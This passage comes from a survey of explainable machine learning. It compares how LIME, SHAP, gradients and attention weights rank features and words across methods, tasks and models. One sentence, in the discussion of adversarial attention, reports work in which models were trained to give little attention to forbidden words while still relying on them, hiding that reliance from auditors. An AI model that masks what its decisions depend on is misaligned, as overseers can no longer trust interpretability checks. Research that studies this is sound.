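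The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. This is partly due to chance, because random rankings have a rank agreement of 14 percent with COMPAS's seven features but 5 percent with German Credit's 20. On news texts averaging about 44 words, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

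*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found a less regular pattern. It compared pairs of methods across many models trained on the same data, using three tabular datasets and one of news texts. No pair consistently disagreed most when it measured disagreement by top features and signs. The ranking of pairs by disagreement was steadier when it measured the distance between scores. For readers who want contrasting explanations, it recommends comparing the gradient with KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP, and KernelSHAP with LIME. On a linear model, one method in each of these pairs gives a coefficient and the other gives a contribution that depends on the case.

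### Comparisons on tree models

Gradients do not work for tree models, so comparisons on trees use other methods. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) applied six local methods to random forests trained on four public datasets. Three were versions of SHAP (KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and one that samples random orders of the features), two were local surrogate models (LIME and one other), and the sixth was Tree Interpreter. Tree Interpreter follows a case down each tree and assigns each change in the average prediction to the feature used in the split. It only adds up numbers that the trees already contain, so it counts as built-in by the rule used here, although Ayad and colleagues call it post-hoc.

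The Adult Income dataset has only 11 features, so any two top-ten lists must share at least nine. Finding at least nine shared features for every pair of methods is therefore not evidence that the methods agree.

German Credit, which has 23 features in this version, is more informative. The three versions of SHAP had the same top ten features, and LIME's top ten included six of them. Two random top-ten lists would share 4.3 features on average, so LIME and SHAP agreed only slightly more than chance. Even KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP put only seven of the ten features in the same positions. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, KernelSHAP and Tree Interpreter gave the same top ten in the same order, which would almost never happen by chance. A built-in and a post-hoc score can therefore agree more closely than two post-hoc scores.

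LIME was the outlier on most of these datasets, but Krishna and colleagues found that it agreed most with the other methods. Half of the methods Ayad and colleagues compared are versions of SHAP, while four of the six Krishna and colleagues compared use gradients. Whether a method looks like an outlier depends on which others it is compared with, so an analyst who runs several methods and trusts the majority may only be choosing the result of the largest group of similar methods.

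In a small example from their galaxy simulations, Sun and colleagues used several methods to compute global scores for the same four features in a single forest. They scaled each set of scores to add up to 1.

| Score | Concentration | Spin | Inner density slope | Baryon fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.303 | 0.241 | 0.267 | 0.188 |
| Permutation importance, held-out data | 0.389 | 0.231 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
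| SHAP | 0.372 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.128 |

All three scores rank the concentration of the dark matter first and the baryon fraction (the share of ordinary matter) last. Impurity importance and SHAP rank the inner density slope second, while permutation importance ranks spin second. SHAP's order here therefore matches that of the built-in score rather than that of the other post-hoc method, but its gap between second and third place is only 0.01, too small to support much of a conclusion. Concentration scores 13 percent higher than the second-ranked feature by impurity importance and 68 percent higher by permutation importance.

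### Why global rankings agree more

Ferrere and colleagues compared a new method with SHAP on five datasets with 8 to 14 features each. Their method, based on functional ANOVA, splits a model's output into the separate effect of each feature and the joint effects of several features. They ranked the features by the average size of the separate effects alone. For XGBoost models, the mean Spearman correlation with TreeSHAP's global ranking was 0.91. For neural networks, it was 0.93 with both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, a faster version of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT.

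The lowest correlation, 0.76, was with TreeSHAP on a bike-rental dataset, and one feature causes most of the disagreement. The day of the week ranks third under TreeSHAP, with 9.9 percent of the total importance, but seventh under functional ANOVA, with 1.5 percent. A likely explanation is that the day mostly changes the effect of the hour, because commuters ride at rush hour on working days. SHAP divides such a joint effect between the two features, while a ranking by separate effects leaves it out.

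As in the freight study, a high correlation can hide disagreement about how to rank the features that matter. In Ferrere and colleagues' data on electrical grid stability, eight of the 12 features each have 10 to 14 percent of the importance for XGBoost, and the other four each have less than 1 percent. Two rankings that separated these groups correctly but ordered the features within each group at random would still have an average correlation of 0.67. The reported correlation of 0.97 on this dataset therefore mostly reflects agreement about which four features hardly matter. Ferrere and colleagues warn that their correlations do not show that the methods agree on single cases or that any of them is accurate.

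*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) compared LIME and SHAP on income and credit data, both on average and for individual people. The two methods' average scores had a high positive correlation, but their rankings of most features differed significantly for individuals. On the Adult Income dataset, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank race, occupation and type of employer higher. Both methods gave similar ranks to age and working hours. An auditor asking whether a model relies more on sex or on race could therefore get a different answer from each method for the same person.

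This comparison is more informative than contrasting Rajbahadur and colleagues' high figures with Krishna and colleagues' low ones. The two studies differ in their methods, models and data, and in whether the rankings are global or local, so they cannot show which difference matters.

### What agreement between similar methods is worth

Agreement between two methods supports a ranking only if they would probably have disagreed if the ranking were wrong. Suppose two unrelated methods agree on the top feature 60 percent of the time when that choice is correct and 15 percent when it is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the choice is correct by four. If two closely related methods agree 95 percent of the time in either case, their agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

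KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP are close to the second situation. Calculated from the scores that Ferrere and colleagues list for the same neural networks, the correlation between the two global rankings averages 0.99, and the rankings are identical on two of the five datasets. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so this is good evidence that the estimates are accurate enough to rank the features, but it doesn't show whether Shapley values are the right quantity to estimate. Ayad and colleagues also tested versions of SHAP on artificial data, where the results were consistent with one another but far from the intended scores.

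Permutation importance and SHAP are less closely related, because only permutation importance uses the true outcomes. When they agree, the features that move the predictions most are also the ones that make them accurate. But both methods usually replace a feature's value with values from other cases, so correlated features can distort both rankings in the same way. Rajbahadur and colleagues removed correlated features before training, so their study does not show whether the two methods would still agree, or would both be wrong, if those features were kept.

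Methods that remove whole columns can also produce similar rankings. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) tested explanation methods on neural networks trained on relational databases, which spread their data over several linked tables. On regression tasks, removing one column at a time gave rankings close to those from two approximations of Shapley values. Agreement depended more on the task than on the type of network, so high agreement on one task may not carry over to another.

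*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, takes a more favourable view. It treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and suggests that disagreement may point to interactions, sparse data or unstable model behaviour. This is a reasonable way to find cases that deserve a closer look. But because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both versions of SHAP, agreement among all three methods is little more evidence for a ranking than agreement between SHAP and LIME.

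Agreement on one model's ranking also does not show that the ranking would stay the same after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) used SHAP to rank the features of 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour size, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48 percent of the time. Several accurate SHAP estimates for any one of these models could agree on the order of these two features, but that order would still depend on the random seed used in training.

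An analyst can learn more by testing competing rankings the same way. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, ranks the features of an XGBoost model by TreeSHAP, split gain and permutation importance. It tests all three rankings, along with ten random selections, using the same feature-removal procedure. A ranking that beats the random selections is better than chance, but TreeSHAP would also have to beat gain and permutation importance to be considered the most faithful of the three.

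## Attention weights as word importance

Neural networks that read text have no split gains, so analysts usually use attention weights as the built-in score. The resulting list can look odd. In the burrito review, BERT's list included the full stop and shared only one word with LIME's. From 2019 to 2022, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. Most of their experiments used small recurrent networks (LSTMs) with a single attention layer, which is also the simplest case to follow.

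### Turning attention into a score for each word

An LSTM first produces a vector h_t for each position t in the text. The attention layer computes a raw score e_t from each vector, converts the raw scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to average the vectors:

α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ exp(e_s)

h = Σ α_t · h_t

The prediction depends on the text only through the average h. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1.

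Transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's language models, have many attention layers, and each layer has several heads that compute separate weights. In each head, every position has its own weights over the positions it reads from. GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, therefore has 144 weights from one position to another. To get a single score per word, the analyst has to choose which weights to use and how to combine them.

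A classifier such as BERT usually predicts from a special token at the start of the text, so analysts read that token's attention weights. For a model that writes an answer, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) averages the weights over the tokens of the answer. It scores a sentence of the source text by adding up the weights on that sentence's tokens.

Different ways of combining attention heads can produce different word rankings. Suppose one head gives "fresh" a weight of 0.50 and "quick" 0.35, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.35. Averaging the heads ranks "quick" first (0.35 against 0.30), but taking the maximum ranks "fresh" first (0.50 against 0.35).

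Each attention weight also multiplies a vector, and the vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.2 adds less to the average than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 1.5. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) mention a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the vectors' lengths.

Such corrections matter more for language models because these models direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, regardless of their meaning. Dangal and Shakya (2026) observed this "attention sink" in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* while measuring how attention falls with distance. Average attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B was 3.7 times as high at the one distance where their sampling reached the start of the text as it was five tokens back. A ranking by average attention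 could therefore put the opening token near the top for almost any text.

### Why a weight on a position is not a weight on a word

An LSTM's vector for a word also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high attention weight on "fresh" may reflect the warning about the hot sauce or the tone of the whole review. In a transformer, every layer mixes information across positions again.

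Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, is designed to trace the weights back to the original words. Suppose a text has two words, A and B. In the first layer, the vector at position B takes 60 percent of its content from A and 40 percent from B, while the vector at A keeps only its own content. In the second layer, the classification token gives position B a weight of 0.9 and position A a weight of 0.1. The last layer's weights alone rank B far ahead. Rollout multiplies the weights through the layers, which gives A a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 and B a score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so A ranks first.

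Neely and colleagues point out that rollout assumes the layers combine tokens linearly and by attention weights alone. Transformers also process each vector with non-linear layers, which rollout ignores. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes in a network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that its scores are Shapley values. SHAP methods are also based on Shapley values, but they divide up a different quantity, so the rankings need not be similar. Neely and colleagues found a mean Kendall's tau of only 0.17 between attention flow and two SHAP methods.

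Attention weights would be incomplete even without any mixing, as some simple algebra shows.

 In the LSTM classifier, the log-odds of a positive verdict are

log-odds = Σ α_t · c_t, with c_t = θ · h_t

where θ holds the coefficients of the final layer and c_t is the log-odds that position t would produce on its own. A position's contribution is its weight times c_t, much as a feature's contribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its value. A position with a weight of 0.6 and a c_t of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a c_t of −3 contributes −0.3. Ranking by attention puts the first of these ahead, although the other moves the prediction five times as far.

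### The case against attention

If attention explains a prediction, it should rank words much as gradients and leave-one-out scores do, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations. They compared an LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The table gives the mean tau, with a range where it differed between classes.

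| Task | LSTM, attention and gradients | LSTM, attention and leave-one-out | No mixing, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Type of anaemia from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
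| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The figures in the last column are high partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. Without mixing, a word's gradient is then its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word, so the attention weight enters both rankings. Leave-one-out scores let the weights change, but their tau with attention was also higher without mixing, by about 0.375 on average. Mixing therefore does seem to weaken the link between attention and words.

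Noise among unimportant words can lower tau, but it would affect every pair of methods. On every dataset except SNLI, the LSTM's gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

To test whether the weights affect the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled them among the positions of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output of a text classifier by no more than 0.01. In one film review, attention highlighted the word "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006. Adversarial weights that highlighted "was" left it at 0.01.

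The formula for the log-odds suggests why. If mixing has spread the negative verdict over the whole review, c_t might lie between −4.8 and −4.4 at every position. The probability then stays between 0.008 and 0.012, whichever word has the highest weight. If only "waste" carried the verdict, with a c_t of −8 and a weight of 0.6, cutting its weight to 0.05 would raise the probability from 0.008 to 0.40. There is some evidence that LSTMs resemble the first case. Bastings and Filippova's *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that Mohankumar and colleagues found LSTM vectors to be very similar across positions.

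The weights mattered more when a few words almost determined the answer. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights often changed the output considerably, and adversarial weights were hard to find.

A follow-up study, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019), found the same pattern in networks trained to predict outcomes such as readmission and death from records of several thousand words. Tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 for LSTMs and 0.55 to 0.89 for networks without mixing. Changing the attention weights left most predictions intact even in the networks without mixing, so mixing cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that long notes repeat the evidence.

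Jain and colleagues also replaced the trained network's attention with weights based on the coefficients of a separate logistic regression. The area under the ROC curve (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one) fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 for predicting death within a year, and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for predicting complications after knee surgery. It fell most, from 0.86 to 0.81, for identifying patients' conditions. The replacement weights often differed considerably from the originals, so a doctor could have seen different words highlighted for a similar prediction.

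### Removing positions in order of attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test for attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

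Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in recurrent networks that attend to whole sentences, for 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is surprising because these networks typically weigh ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. Attention usually beat the random order. But in every network that mixed words or sentences, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

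This fits the formula for the log-odds, where the gradient with respect to α_t is c_t, the part of a contribution that the attention weight does not include. Multiplying c_t by α_t gives the whole contribution, and ranking by this product often required slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone.

How much the network mixed information between words made a large difference. Recurrent networks that attended to hundreds of words often kept their decision until a large share of the positions had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner when each vector drew only on the two words to either side, and sooner still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. The results are therefore evidence mainly against using attention to rank importance in networks that mix words widely. They cover only classification, where a change of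 class is a meaningful threshold.

### The reply: attention was trained with the rest

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so it could not have produced weights imposed from outside. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving a single output, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one.

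They first checked which tasks need attention at all by training networks with equal weights on every position. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.934 with equal weights and 0.942 with learned ones on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.960 and 0.964 on AG News. They dropped both datasets, since attention cannot explain much where the network hardly needs it. This finding weakens the most striking result in Jain and Wallace's table, the tau of about 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups, but it does not explain the other results. On the diabetes task, learned weights raised F1 from 0.706 to 0.775, and tau with gradients was still only 0.38 to 0.47.

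To find a fairer rival, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network for each dataset to minimise

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Such rivals exist, though they were less extreme than the weights found text by text. On long film reviews, one matched the original network's F1 of about 0.90 while its attention differed by an average of 0.41, on a scale that ends at 0.69.

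They then tested whether the attention weights point to useful words. They trained a simple model on the task that sees each word without its context and uses fixed attention weights from another source. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
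| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple model learned, so they are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, anaemia, they did as well as the original weights, but they also differed less from the originals than on the other tasks.

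This is good evidence that trained attention finds words that help with the task, but it is faithful only if the LSTM's own prediction depends on those words. The adversarial networks show that a model's attention can differ from what its prediction depends on, because they predicted well while their attention was a poor guide to useful words. Bastings and Filippova describe a more worrying case, in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. An auditor who saw only the attention weights could miss that reliance.

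Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on which kind of explanation the reader wants, a plausible one or a faithful one. They see no reason to reject work that uses attention for plausible explanations, but they warn against treating it as the one true account of a prediction.

Vashishth and colleagues objected that the 2019 studies had tested attention on a single type of task, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. Equal weights substantially damage machine translation, for instance, while random weights hardly affect text classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the adversarial training on question answering and sentence inference, where the training failed to produce different attention. The experiments with altered weights may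 therefore not generalise. The weak correlations between attention and gradients are harder to dismiss on these grounds, since Jain and Wallace did include question answering and found taus of only 0.17 to 0.30 there.

### Using a method built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone would use attention to measure word importance. Most researchers in the debate wanted to know which words mattered most to a prediction, usually so that a developer could understand the model. Saliency methods, such as gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and leave-one-out, address that question directly. They take into account the whole calculation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Researchers were even judging attention by its agreement with gradients, which they could have used instead.

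The main practical advantage of attention weights is that they require no extra computation, but Bastings and Filippova consider this a weak argument because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They still consider attention useful for research on what individual heads do, and in tools with a different aim. In one study they cite, people finished a task faster when they saw attention weights that had been trained with human supervision.

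The argument makes a strong case about what attention omits, but it does not show that a saliency method ranks words correctly. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of these methods have produced unintuitive results. Deleting a word can also create a text unlike any in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word was important.

Choosing among saliency methods became a bigger problem once researchers compared them on transformers. Neely and colleagues applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP to an LSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets. They used raw attention weights for the LSTM and rollout for DistilBERT. The table gives the mean tau, excluding pairs where one method is a version of the other.

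| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with post-hoc methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Post-hoc methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

For the LSTM, attention was the outlier, as Jain and Wallace had found. For DistilBERT, the post-hoc methods agreed with attention slightly more than with one another. If a low tau proved attention wrong, it would also prove nearly all the post-hoc methods wrong. Even the two versions of SHAP had taus of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other on DistilBERT.

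Agreement also varied by task, which the averages don't show. On SNLI, the LSTM's attention had taus of 0.22 to 0.32 with LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which had taus of 0.17 to 0.27 with one another. On pairs of questions from Quora, its attention had taus of only 0.01 to 0.10 with the five methods. But setting all the attention weights equal lowered the LSTM's accuracy on Quora only from 83.0 to 82.9 percent. The same change lowered DistilBERT's accuracy from 88.8 to 83.2 percent on Quora and from 77.9 to 59.9 percent on an inference dataset other than SNLI. DistilBERT's accuracy clearly depended on its attention, which makes it a better test case than the LSTM.

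*A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a later paper by the same team, argues that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, partly because several rankings of the same words can be equally reasonable. When two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, for example, it is unclear which should rank higher.

Their 2021 paper recommended diagnostic tests instead of correlation. The later one recommends combining such tests with asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition. Human intuition can only establish whether an explanation is plausible, so the diagnostic tests are needed to judge whether a ranking is faithful.

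### Attention in large language models

The experiments of 2019 to 2022 used networks that are tiny by current standards, and nearly all of these networks classified text. In later work, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyzes the relation between attention and other scores mathematically, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure how well attention can predict the effect of removing part of a text.

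Their method, AT2, is based on the observation that some attention heads are more useful than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, was given a report of an American football game and asked about a kicker's shortest field goal. The model's answer included that he made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. When the researchers averaged all the heads, an apparently arbitrary token scored highest.

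AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient:

score of a source = Σ θ_lh × (attention from the answer to the source in head h of layer l)

Averaging is the special case where all the coefficients are equal. In the earlier example, coefficients of 1 and 0 would rank "fresh" first, and swapping them would rank "quick" first.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example texts. For each text, they removed a random half of the tokens 32 separate times and recorded the probability that the model would still give its original answer. They then chose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that probability. To remove a token, they blocked attention to it in every layer and head, so no other position could pick up its content. This training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of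 the model, but it only has to be done once, and a new text requires no removals.

They tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model whose answers they traced to its intermediate thoughts. They measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random removals. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both measures. It performed about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each text, a method close to LIME that needs at least 32 runs of the language model per text. AT2 took less than half the time of one run. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

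Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores also improved the model's answers to questions that require facts from two passages placed among irrelevant ones. The improvement was larger than with average attention or with a separate linear model based on 32 removals.

These results suggest that averaging the heads caused part of the trouble with attention. AT2's training and tests both define importance as the effect of removal, so the results do not show that it is faithful in other senses. The comparison with gradients was also limited, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a word. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this sensitivity from the word's actual contribution. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients estimate that contribution and might have done better. By the rule used here, AT2 is also a post-hoc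 score, because its coefficients are fitted separately, although the attention weights it combines are built-in.

Dangal and Shakya tested whether attention has a causal effect by changing it. They added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16 to 24 percent more attention in the two models for which the paper reports figures. If attention to these tokens helped the models keep track of context, prediction should have improved.

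GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, although that result comes from only two random seeds. Adding commas at likely clause boundaries did less harm than adding random words. With the word to be predicted 80 tokens away, commas lowered GPT-2's probability for it by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive.

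Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the models were never trained with the altered attention. The intervention also changed every head in the same way, so it cannot rule out that a few heads matter a lot, as AT2's results suggest. The check that attention had shifted covered only tokens five places back, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 tokens or more.

A second experiment by Dangal and Shakya is less convincing. They asked models to recall a name from one of four similar facts and concluded that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict success. But at 80 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B had lost 90 percent of its attention and succeeded in 58.5 percent of trials, while OPT-1.3B had lost 82 percent and succeeded in 84 percent. The model that lost more attention did worse, as we would expect if attention and recall were linked, though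 two models are too few to establish a link.

The question also matters beyond explanation, because some systems save memory by discarding the tokens that have received the least attention so far. If a token's importance lies in what its vector contains, such a system could discard tokens the model still needs. Dangal and Shakya raise this possibility but do not test it.

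## Whether different models give the same ranking

Feature rankings from two models can disagree even when both rankings are correct, because the models may use different features. A bank that replaces its scoring model with an equally accurate one needs to know whether the reasons it gives applicants will change. An auditor who can't look inside a company's language model might study a public one instead, which helps only if both models rely on the same parts of the text.

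### Four kinds of text classifier

Lai and colleagues took the burrito review from a set of 12,000 Yelp reviews. They also used single sentences from film reviews, and 1,200 reviews that the models had to classify as genuine or made up by paid writers. For every model and text, they computed the built-in, LIME and SHAP scores, then compared the top words by Jaccard similarity.

With all three methods, the SVM and XGBoost shared more of their top-ranked words with each other than with the neural networks. In the plots in Lai, Cai and Tan's *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance*, the Jaccard similarity on Yelp ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.5 for the SVM and XGBoost, from 0.1 to 0.4 for XGBoost and the LSTM, and from 0 to 0.3 for XGBoost and BERT, depending on the method and the length of the list. For two top-ten lists, a similarity of 0.25 means four shared words, and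 0.1 means about two.

One likely reason is that the SVM and XGBoost use only which words a text contains, not their order. Each also has a single built-in score per word, so "favorite" ranks high in every review that contains it, whereas the attention that an LSTM or BERT gives to "favorite" changes with the rest of the text. The neural networks' top words did vary more from one review to the next, and XGBoost had the narrowest range of top words.

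Lai and colleagues expected the models to agree more on the one or two most important words than on longer lists, but they found no consistent trend. With built-in scores on the film sentences, the top one or two words for XGBoost and the LSTM matched less often than random words would. Overlap on these sentences mostly rose as the lists got longer, but longer lists also overlap more by chance.

The figures for BERT's attention are the least certain because two versions of the supplement describe them differently. One takes the weights from a marker at the start of the text in a 12-layer network, and the other from a marker at the end in an 8-layer network. BERT's overlap with the SVM also varied by layer, generally rising from the first layer to the later ones within a range of about 0.10 to 0.25. It was slightly higher when Lai and colleagues averaged the attention heads than when they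 took the maximum.

### Why LIME makes models look more alike

Post-hoc methods usually gave two models more similar lists than built-in scores did, and LIME increased the similarity most. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME depends only on a model's predictions. Two models that give similar predictions for shortened reviews will get similar LIME scores, even if they work differently.

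LIME was also the only one of the three methods that followed the same procedure for every model. The built-in scores were different quantities for different models, and SHAP came in separate versions for the linear SVM, trees and neural networks. Some of the differences between models under SHAP may therefore come from the software.

The SVM was the one exception to this uniformity because it returned only a predicted class, not a probability. Lai and colleagues therefore gave LIME a value of 0.999 for one class and 0.001 for the other, so LIME could detect only whether deleting words changed the predicted class. A deletion that moved the SVM's score much closer to the threshold without crossing it didn't change the values LIME received. This may be why LIME's list for the burrito review includes only five of the words with the SVM's largest coefficients, even though LIME can recover a linear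 model's coefficients from the model's raw scores.

Producing similar rankings for different models does not necessarily make a method better. A method that always chose the longest words in a review would give every model the same list and explain none of them. The words that LIME and SHAP selected were closer to the overall mix of parts of speech in the texts than those selected by built-in methods, with some exceptions for the neural networks. If two models use different words, a method that makes them look alike obscures that difference.

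LIME and SHAP did not reliably agree on the same model, although Lai and colleagues had expected them to because both treat a prediction as a sum of contributions. The pair of methods that overlapped most, out of the three, varied with the task and the model. LIME and SHAP agreed especially poorly on the LSTM. For the SVM, SHAP should be close to the built-in score, because SHAP measures each word's value relative to that word's average, which is near zero for most words.

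### The same verdict for different reasons

As we might expect, the SVM's and the LSTM's lists of important words generally overlapped more on the film sentences when the two models made the same prediction than when they made different ones. But with LIME on Yelp, and with all three methods on the fake reviews, the lists overlapped less when their predictions matched.

Two models can classify a review differently even when the same words rank highest in both, because a small difference in weights can change the prediction near the decision threshold. Suppose one model gives "fresh" a weight of +2.0 and "limited" −1.9, while another gives them +1.9 and −2.0. The first classifies the review as positive and the second as negative, yet the same two words have the largest absolute weights in both.

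The groups of texts on which the models disagreed were also small. The test set of fake and genuine reviews had 240 texts, of which the SVM misclassified 13.7 percent and the LSTM 11.6 percent, so the two models disagreed on at most about 61. The result is good evidence that models can give the same label for different reasons, but weak evidence that their important features overlap less when they agree than when they disagree.

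### How much of the effect of length is chance

Lai and colleagues found less overlap between models and between methods for longer texts, and some of the decline is due to chance. In the supplement's plots, the rank correlation between a text's length and its overlap between models is as low as about −0.8 on Yelp and −0.6 on the film sentences. These correlations were not corrected for chance.

Chance could make two top-ten lists overlap more in short reviews than in long ones. Suppose the lists always share four words for good reasons, and the other six on each list are random. In a review with 40 different words, the lists share one more word on average, for a Jaccard of 0.33. In a review with 160 different words, they share an average of 0.23 more, for a Jaccard of 0.27. Very short reviews add to the effect because their lists have to overlap.

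The correlation between text length and agreement also became more negative as the lists grew longer, as we would expect if chance were responsible, because longer lists overlap more by chance. But in a few comparisons between LIME and other methods, agreement rose with text length. Chance can only lower the correlation, so in those cases the real agreement must have been higher in longer texts. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a decline, so a correlation of −0.8 could reflect a modest one. Recomputing the correlations with a chance-corrected index would show how much of the negative correlation remains.

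### Trees and linear models

On tabular data, Thackshanaramana B compared SHAP explanations across five types of model: three boosting programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and logistic regression. Training each type on 24 datasets, with three random seeds and default settings, gave 360 models. The datasets had between 4 and 856 features. The comparison covered only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class. There were 9,351 sets of five explanations, and each set gave ten pairs to compare, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

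The mean Spearman correlation between feature rankings was 0.676 for two tree models and 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression. The difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. The table gives the mean for each pair of models.

| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.612 | 0.425 |
| LightGBM | – | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.415 |
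| CatBoost | – | – | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | – | – | – | 0.398 |

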